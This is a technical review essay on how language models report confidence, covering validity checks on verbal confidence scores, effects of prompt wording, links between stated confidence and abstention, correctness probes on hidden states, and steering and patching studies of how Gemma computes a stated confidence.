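*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) analyses data in which 33 models each answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Cacioli proposes checking such scores before interpreting them, as users of personality tests first look for people who answered "true" to everything.

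The check splits the confidence scores at a chosen cut-off and counts the wrong answers above it and the right answers below it. The signal is invalid at that cut-off if at least 95% of the wrong answers fall above it and there are enough wrong answers to be sure of this. It is also invalid if at least half of the right answers fall below the cut-off. To be valid, a signal must also give low confidence measurably more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

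With the cut-off at 50, 24 of the 33 models were invalid. With the cut-off between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were valid. A system that withheld every answer below 50% would therefore withhold almost no answers from most of these models, even though the ranking of their answers was often informative, with an average AUROC of 0.70. At the extreme, Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.498. A model could also pass the check while ranking its answers barely better than chance, as Gemma 3 12B did at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505.

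Cacioli also analysed 20 models that had to keep or withdraw their answers to 452 two-option questions. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong ones. Yet on MMLU, both models' numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC about 0.77). Across the 20 models, success in one format was unrelated to success in the other (rank correlation −0.07). The two formats were tested on different questions, so format may not be the whole cause, but different kinds of request evidently don't all elicit the same confidence from a model.

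These verdicts are unreliable for accurate models, because the check depends on errors. It needs at least 35 to certify that a model is confident about everything, and half of the 20 models made fewer. On random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also chose several of the rules using the same data. The paper's first version reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong, but this was because the software had logged 71 refusals as confident mistakes.

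Coarse scores also make methods harder to compare. A common test rejects the least confident answers first and tracks the accuracy of the rest. When many answers share a score, the result depends on how the researcher draws the curve between the available points. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), changing only the way of drawing the curve moved one method, scoring confidence by agreement among samples, from best to worst. For verbal confidence, the paper proposes averaging over the digits the model might have produced, weighted by their token probabilities, which gives a finer score without further calls to the model.

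### How the request is worded

Rewording the request for confidence modestly changes the score a model gives a fixed answer, though it shouldn't. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions and asked each model for its confidence again. One new prompt paraphrased the request. The other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one. The scores moved by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers the score crossed an 80% threshold.

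Whether the shifts after rewording are large depends on how much the scores vary when the wording stays the same. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that repeated self-ratings on the same question had an average standard deviation of 2 to almost 13 points across six combinations of model and test. If ratings follow a normal distribution, two of them differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, or about 2 to 14 points here. The shifts after rewording fall inside that range. Claude's ratings came from random sampling, so some of the movement in its scores could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek, which Meyer and colleagues ran at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most probable token.

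Rewording also changed how well the scores separated right from wrong answers. For Claude, AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the paraphrase and 0.909 with the reversed question. But Claude made only eight errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change AUROC by as much as 0.125. With so few errors, the experiment is poor evidence about which wording is best, though it is good evidence that rewording changes the scores.

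Other experimenters have varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage) and the noun, asking for the "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" that an answer is correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the scores of larger models correlate more closely across such prompts. Correlation only shows that the answers keep roughly the same ranking by confidence, so a larger model might still report higher numbers under one wording than another.

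With small models, the effect of wording can look small compared with the overall error. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 points, and asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed this gap by less than 10 points in four of the five models. Wording also sometimes affected whether a model gave a readable score at all. After one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B almost never gave one on three of the five benchmarks, although it did much better with most other prompts. The models answered again under each version of the task, so these comparisons mix changes in the answers with changes in confidence.

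### Confidence and the decision to commit

If stated confidence changes with authorship and wording, and sometimes barely changes with the answer, it might measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it measures how committed the model is to its answer.

The experiment had two stages, modelled on studies in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a reward. In the first stage, the model answered a question by giving only an option number. It then saw the question and its answer in a separate prompt and reported its confidence, either as a number or on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second stage, it saw the same question and answer in another separate prompt and had to either output the answer to a user or abstain. Nothing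 in the first stage mentioned abstaining, so the model could not have adjusted its reported confidence to fit that choice.

Kumaran ran four models without step-by-step reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, he computed token-probability confidence from the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling it on separate questions to match accuracy. For each kind of confidence he then calculated

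$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive value means the score is a better predictor of whether the model will commit to its answer than of whether the answer is right.

On the ten-step scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. The median for token probabilities was 0.02, so they predicted the two outcomes about equally well. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step scale. In every combination, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so abstention had some connection with correctness.

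The gap alone doesn't show that verbal confidence measures anything besides correctness. A model could report 90% confidence on a hundred answers, of which 90 are right, and 60% on another hundred, of which 60 are right, and abstain whenever it reports 60%. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated and would predict abstention with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. That gap of 0.30 is larger than any that Kumaran found on the ten-step scale, and it arises only because a threshold turns a graded estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

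Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by fitting a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token-probability confidence, then keeping the residual, the part that the line misses. He argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness. It predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When he instead removed from token-probability confidence what verbal confidence could predict, the residual predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

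This argument also has a gap. If the model abstains when its verbal confidence is low, a score that is too low by chance will lead it to abstain. The residual would then consist largely of such random errors and would predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The analysis does rule out errors that affect only the report, so the report and the decision share something unrelated to the truth. This could be a readiness to commit or an error common to two similar evaluations of the same answer. A common error is quite plausible because the requests for confidence and for a decision open with the same sentences and present the same question and answer, while the token probabilities come from a different prompt. A confidence request with a very different layout would help distinguish the two possibilities.

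The gap does not depend on one prompt or one type of model. It persisted when Kumaran removed a warning to be cautious from the decision prompt. It also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four benchmarks, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities again had a gap near zero in the seven combinations where he could compute them. But they were a weaker basis for comparison there, because a reasoning model's answer is usually determined before it writes the final token. Verbal confidence was the better predictor of correctness in four of the seven.

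### Inside Gemma

Kumaran then looked inside Gemma 4 31B for the decision whether to abstain, using the residual stream just after the model's answer. Earlier work on Gemma 3 27B had linked this position to stated confidence. Although the model had not yet received any prompt about abstaining, a probe at this position predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The decision signal was also nearly categorical. Its values formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

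Some of this contrast is to be expected, because a model's activations should predict its own next step better than they predict the truth. The model ran at temperature 0, so its decision followed from the question, the answer and a fixed instruction, and it had already processed the question and answer by then. But if the model never learned whether Babbage was born in Cambridge, no probe can find that fact in it. The result still adds to the behavioural tests by showing that most of what determines the decision is already present right after the answer, and that the probe captures more of it than the three confidence scores do together.

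To test for a causal effect, Kumaran made one steering vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low token-probability confidence. The two vectors pointed in partly the same direction, so he removed the shared part from each. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining verbal-confidence vector made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The remaining token-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained, so each signal has some influence of its own on abstention in this model. In Gemma 3 27B, the two vectors were too similar to separate.

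### How much of the effect runs through confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026, now in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) had already steered models' confidence to change whether they abstained. The models first answered 1,000 four-option questions, then received the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Adding verbal confidence improved the prediction in all four models, although it was worse at predicting correctness.

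The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstention option and 25 on which the preference was weak. They applied the vector at strengths from −2 to +2. Without steering, the abstention rate was 28.2%. With steering, averaged over layers 30 to 40, it fell from 66.5% at −2 to 7.0% at +2.

To find out how the steering worked, they used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. One regression estimates how much the cause changes the intermediate variable, or mediator, which gives a coefficient $a$. Another estimates how much the mediator changes the outcome while the cause stays fixed, which gives $b$. The effect that passes through the mediator is $a \times b$. With two mediators the total is, approximately,

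$$c \approx c' + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

where $c'$ is the direct effect, the part that passes through neither.

The total effect was −0.82. Because the outcome is a yes or no, this is a change in log-odds, so each unit of steering strength multiplied the odds of abstaining by $e^{-0.82}$, or 0.44. Going from −2 to +2 lowers the log-odds by 3.28, enough to reduce the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The first mediator, the shift in confidence from the abstention option to the best real answer, accounted for −0.55, or 67% of the total. The second, a change in how likely the model was to abstain at the same level of confidence (its policy), accounted for −0.22, or 26%. The direct effect was −0.32. The three parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds do not sum exactly in this kind of model.

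The 67% is less informative than it looks because the first mediator includes the probability of the abstention option. The model took the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the four answers. A large enough shift towards the real answers is therefore the same event as not abstaining, and any intervention that changed the decision would have to change these probabilities. The steering vector also came from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may represent a tendency to answer as much as confidence. Mediation analysis assumes that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome, but the researchers controlled only the steering and did not separately control the shift in confidence.

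A more convincing test would use a measure of confidence that doesn't contain the outcome, such as the probabilities of the four answers when there is no option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues measured that confidence in the first round but did not steer the model in that round. They fit probes to the activations just before the model's first-round answer. These probes explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence, and much of what they captured about one score was missing from the other. A probe for correctness at the same position reached an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as token-probability confidence (0.62).

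The steering results show that a signal can strongly affect whether a model answers while only weakly separating right answers from wrong ones. When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma kept the answers it was already giving, the added answers were right about 51% of the time, about 8 points less often than the original ones.

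## What probes read from hidden states

When a model states 80% confidence in a wrong answer, it may still have computed information that distinguishes that answer from a correct one. Researchers look for this information by training probes on the model's hidden states, which are the vectors in its residual stream. The correctness probes in the Gemma experiments reached AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.66, but other studies have found much stronger signals. It is harder to determine what these signals are than to find them.

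### Building a correctness probe

The recipe used by Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, is typical. They put each question to a model 32 times and checked every answer, which gave each question a label such as 15 right out of 32, or 47%. They also saved the last layer's vector $h$ at the final token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. Then they fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

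$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

came as close as possible to the share of right answers. They used 2,048 to 8,192 questions per task and kept a fifth of them for testing. The formula depends on $h$ only through $w \cdot h$, so the probe measures how far the vector lies along a single direction. Other labels are possible, and Kumaran and colleagues trained some probes on correctness and others on stated confidence.

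Teplica and colleagues' probe estimates P(IK), the "probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) cites two other early papers, by Burns and colleagues (2022) and Azaria and Mitchell (2023), for the finding that simple classifiers can often decode from hidden states whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues did this without labelled examples.

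Later work has confirmed that the signal exists, at least in small open-weight models. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes beat verbal confidence in all three domains tested, and that the information was easiest to read in the middle layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". But probe performance varies a lot. Teplica and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a probe's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 across eight models on trivia questions, while the probe for Llama 2 13B scored 0.501 on one set of school science questions.

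### An accuracy signal the model doesn't report

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy if its hidden states contain a good estimate of that accuracy. They examined the geometry of the signals for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

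The researchers asked the model to solve problems and rate its confidence, both separately and together. One prompt asked it to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. A third asked for both. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each prompt and measured accuracy as the share of right answers in 50 attempts.

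In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction separated right from wrong answers with a Cohen's $d$ of 1.88, meaning the two groups' averages lay 1.88 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. Position along the direction also correlated at 0.80 with graded accuracy grouped into bins. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation, and a probe for stated confidence explained up to 85%.

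The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite ones. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in all three models, and conclude that poor verbal calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference of averages, such as the mean activation on high-confidence cases minus the mean on low-confidence ones. The confidence and accuracy directions were weakly aligned when the model only had to rate itself, with a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21, but they opposed each other when the joint prompt also asked it to solve the problem, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that signs of effort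 are mistaken for engagement, which inflates confidence on hard problems.

The name is a little misleading because the model hadn't reasoned about anything yet when the activations were taken. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the activations came from the end of the prompt. The directions had therefore already reversed when the model had only read that it would have to solve the problem.

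### What right angles do and don't imply

It is tempting to read "orthogonal" as "independent", but the two can come apart. Suppose that a vector has only two numbers and that they are always equal, as in (0.9, 0.9) for one question and (0.2, 0.2) for another. A probe that reads the first number and a probe that reads the second have orthogonal directions, yet they agree on every question. In general, the covariance between two probes' scores is

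$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top} \Sigma\, w_c$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A cosine of zero guarantees a covariance of zero only if the activations vary equally in all directions, and a language model's don't.

A small cosine is also common in a large space. Two random directions in Qwen2.5 7B's 3,584-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A value under 0.04 therefore shows that the probes are not aligned, but it isn't evidence that the model actively separates the two signals. The result also depends on how the direction is defined, since the difference of averages gave a cosine of +0.26 in the same model.

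Miao and Ungar saw part of this problem and ran further checks, using ten directions for each signal instead of one. When they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The best-matched combinations of the two sets still had correlations of up to 0.40. So most of what the probes read is separate, but accuracy and stated confidence are somewhat related.

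None of these checks can rule out that the model uses its accuracy signal when it states its confidence, because a later layer could read the signal along one direction and write the result along another. The natural test would be to push activations along the accuracy direction and see whether stated confidence changes, but Miao and Ungar pushed along the confidence direction instead.

### Steering confidence towards the probe

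To get a steering vector, they asked each question with eleven versions of the confidence request, most of which included a note telling the model to be cautious or to trust itself. For each question, they subtracted the average activation on runs with confidence below 25% from the average on runs with confidence above 75%, then averaged these differences across questions. The runs being compared share a question but can have different notes, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious.

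Steering with the vector changes the model's stated confidence, whatever the vector represents. On general-knowledge questions, Llama's average stated confidence was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% at the strongest negative setting reported and 88.3% at the strongest positive one. Qwen's average moved much less, from 62.2% to 77.0%. A vector made from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on the other three datasets, and vectors from the base models also changed it in their instruction-tuned versions.

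Moving every score in the same direction can't calibrate a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a steering strength for each question. Their target was the accuracy probe's estimate of how likely the model was to solve the problem. They had already measured, on separate questions, how much confidence each strength produced, so they could look up the one that matched the target. They then had the model state its confidence 50 times under steering and averaged the results.

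| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Mean absolute error, unsteered | Mean absolute error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the paper's claim of four to seven. The mean absolute error also fell substantially. It compares confidence with accuracy on each question, so a low value is harder to get by luck than a low ECE.

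This is an impressive way to make a model's words more reliable, but it adds less as an explanation because the good estimate comes from the probe. Anyone with enough access to steer the model could print that estimate without steering the model. The comparison doesn't include the probe's own score, so we can't tell whether passing the estimate through the model improved or degraded it. The method also needs a separate run for the rating.

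### Where the signal comes from

Teplica and colleagues asked which parts of the model produce the signal that a P(IK) probe reads. Their "shared circuits" hypothesis is that the components that retrieve the answer also supply the information about uncertainty. The alternative is that separate components compute how uncertain the model should be.

They tested this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they replaced the embeddings of the name with zeros, which spoils both the answer and the probe's output. Then they restored the original activation at one location at a time and measured how far each recovered. If $m$ is the probability of the correct first token and $p$ is the probe's output, the hypothesis predicts

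$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A location that brings the answer halfway back should also bring the probe halfway back.

The prediction held up well in eight models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. It explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases and did better than randomly shuffled locations at the 5% significance level in 403 of 414 tests. A second experiment ablated whole attention or MLP layers. Accuracy and probe output again moved together more than expected by chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the fit was looser, with a median of 33% of the variation explained. Ablating random groups of components had related effects on accuracy and the probe in nearly every combination, though the relationship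 was often weak.

The probe's confidence and the probability of the correct answer usually rose and fell together, but there were exceptions. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run.

Some of the overlap is hard to avoid because the probe reads the last layer at the position where the model is about to answer. An intervention that stops the answer's information from reaching that position will probably disturb the probe too. Teplica and colleagues also acknowledge that zeroing some MLP layers damages the model's ability to produce coherent language. The causal tracing also left out questions on which the model gave the correct token a probability of 5% or less. This is a more serious limitation for studying overconfidence,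 because it excludes the confident errors that most need explaining.

The result is compatible with Miao and Ungar's because one component can write to several directions at once, and the two studies examined different things. Teplica and colleagues traced a probe, which is not part of the model, and left stated confidence for later work.

### Decodable but unused

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the last layer of image models that count objects, probes could read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the output. Changing activations in the middle layers did affect the output, although probes could barely read the count from them.

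In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the information had often reached the last layer.

This supports Miao and Ungar's idea that a model can fail to use information it has, but it weakens any explanation of a score based only on a probe. A more awkward possibility is that the probe is detecting only an obscure name or a difficult topic, rather than an estimate of correctness. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.84 on anatomy questions but only 0.61 on abstract algebra.

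### Could another model's activations do as well?

If a probe only detects hard questions, it shouldn't need the hidden states of the model that answers them. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations on the same question. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's activations did.

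That result seriously weakens the claim that these probes read self-knowledge. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a signal of one model's success could also predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own activations had a small advantage for factual questions but none for mathematics. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's own activations predicted better in 11 of 12 factual combinations, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers. The advantage grew towards the later layers, as expected if it reflects what each model manages to recall.

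The selection handicaps the outside model, because any sign of its own success in its activations now favors the wrong prediction. But the same handicap applied to mathematics and produced no gap there, so it probably isn't the full explanation. Even taken at face value, the private part of the signal is small compared with the part that any similar model could supply. When the researchers reduced questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power for factual questions remained.

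### Recall that leads to the wrong answer

Charles Babbage is famous and has strong links to Cambridge, so the error about his birthplace is unlikely to look like ignorance in the model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of error, using the example of the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

They gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and divided the wrong answers by their cause. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as "associated", meaning it came from a learned link with the subject. Otherwise they counted it as "unassociated", closer to a guess. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and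 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detection methods separated Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that recall can produce a falsehood as easily as a fact.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they are labelled, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject as much as a typical correct answer does. The researchers recognise this, but point out that altering the representation of the subject or of the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers alike.

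Llama answered correctly more often about popular subjects, but popularity is not a reliable proxy for correctness. For the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors. For the most viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A probe that had learned only to recognise famous names would do well across the whole set but miss the errors that people are likely to meet when they ask about well-known subjects.

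*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, its truth signal tends to depend on information that flows from the question to the answer. When the model lacks that knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the answer it has generated. A single probe score could therefore mean different things on different questions.

### The model's opinion of its answer

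A probe might also detect the model's own assessment of its answer, which usually matches the truth but doesn't have to. Lu separated the two by collecting cases where they disagree. He sampled eight answers to each question from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, kept one right and one wrong answer, and asked the model in a separate turn whether each was correct. In one example, the model answered that 14 × 14 is 197, then judged that answer correct with a probability of 0.86.

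A direction that represents correctness should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, while a direction that represents the model's own judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu fitted a plain correct-minus-wrong direction on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the direction matched the model's judgement more often than not, scoring the endorsed wrong answer higher between 57% and 87% of the time.

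He then tried to split the direction in two. Let $\mu_A$ be the average activation for right answers that the model endorses, $\mu_B$ for right answers it rejects, $\mu_C$ for wrong answers it endorses and $\mu_D$ for wrong answers it rejects. The two parts are

$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\bigr], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\bigr]$$

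When Lu applied the two directions to the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, but the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing. The gap remained after he controlled for the answer's length and its token probabilities.

One possible explanation for scores that far below 0.5 is that yes-or-no labels are too coarse. If the model endorses right answers more firmly than the wrong ones it also endorses, the "correctness" direction still contains some self-judgement, which is always wrong in these cases.

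That last point limits what the test can show about probes in general. Lu kept only confident disagreements, which are by construction cases where the model's assessment has failed, so a probe that reads the model's best estimate must fail on them too. Such a probe can't catch these errors, but it may still help explain a confidence score, which is supposed to express the model's own evaluation of its answer. Lu notes, however, that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer as well as a check on whether it is right.

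### Replies to the objections

Many probe failures may come from the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on cases where the model complies with its instructions. In these cases the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide, so the probe cannot learn which one to track. A probe trained on mixed cases, including labelled ones where the two answers differ, recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model tested. This probe had more training data, and the result has not yet been repeated on other tasks, but it shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

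*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates probes on data where the true answer is the less likely text, contradicts a persona's beliefs or breaks an instruction. It also proposes a probe trained on elementary facts paired with conflicting instructions.

Better data can't settle what the labels mean, though. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that labels based on facts about the world are poor proxies for what a model knows. A statement about something absent from the training data is neither true nor false for the model, but a two-way probe must classify it as one or the other, and sometimes does so with high confidence.

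### Features with a known job

Another reply is to probe only features that the model has been shown to use. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features predict correctness better when the prompts change.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether a model will answer a prompt correctly. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls between two bounds. Earlier research had described the intermediate results a model needs to solve this task. Huang and colleagues used interventions to find where Llama 3 8B represents these results in its residual stream. To judge a new prompt, they copy the relevant activation from it into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the copied result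 implies they should, the model has probably computed that result properly, and they predict a correct answer.

The table gives AUROCs for predicting correctness before and after a change to the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Task and change | Token probabilities | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
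|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

On the price task, the ordinary probe was the best of the three methods until the currency format changed, when it became the worst. Over ten such changes, counterfactual simulation did best in eight. Part of the benefit came from using the causal locations. On three of the five tasks, ordinary probes trained there held up better than probes at the last prompt token, by 0.02 to 0.22. But location alone was not enough, since on the price task such a probe still fell from 0.955 to 0.693.

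The method depends on already knowing how the model solves the task. That is realistic for comparing prices but much less so for MMLU, whose questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format. On MMLU, token probabilities were also slightly better than the method before the prompts changed. The method also tests whether the model is using the process that usually gives right answers. If Cheang and colleagues are right, the model produces the wrong answer "Cambridge" for Babbage's birthplace by much the same process that gives it correct facts about famous people, so a check on that process could miss the error.

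## Tracing how a stated confidence is computed

Probes can detect information that a model never uses, so finding out how a model produces a stated confidence requires interventions. Two groups have tried this, and they describe their findings very differently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran and colleagues) traces Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence to the model's evaluation, as the answer ends, of how well the answer fits the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated confidence in two models of about 3 billion parameters to a small set of components that, by its account, respond in much the same way whether or not the answer is correct.

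### On request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a trivia question and an answer it had produced earlier. The prompt continued with a newline, instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, where the model had to produce its rating. More than a hundred tokens separated the newline from the colon.

The model might compute its confidence at the colon, by looking back at the question and answer after reading the request for a rating. The paper calls this the just-in-time hypothesis. Under the alternative, cached retrieval, the model evaluates the answer as it ends, stores the result in the residual stream there, and retrieves it at the colon. The newline is a good place to look for a stored result because attention heads can't draw on later positions, so the model has no access to the request when it computes anything there.

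Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer back gives the same activations at the newline as generating it would. That is true only if all the earlier text is identical, but it differed here because the prompt that produced the answers had opened with the confidence instructions. So, strictly, the experiments show what Gemma does when it reads an answer that the prompt describes as its own.

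### Steering, patching and ablating the newline

The first experiment used steering. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 25 "No chance" trials from the average on 25 "Almost certain" trials. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it had the opposite effect, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the colon, but in later layers (30 to 35). It had no effect at the token just after the newline.

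These results are evidence that the newline plays a part in confidence, and the order of the layers fits storage followed by retrieval. But they don't rule out a just-in-time computation that uses the newline as one of its inputs. For instance, if the newline held only information about how familiar the answer was, steering might change that information and so change the rating.

Steering also pushes activations artificially, which patching avoids. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer's embeddings in 200 high-confidence trials, Gemma's confidence fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the newline's original activation in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, this would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the next token's activation recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the colon's activation in late layers recovered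 almost everything, which is inevitable because the unembedding matrix turns the colon's vector directly into the rating.

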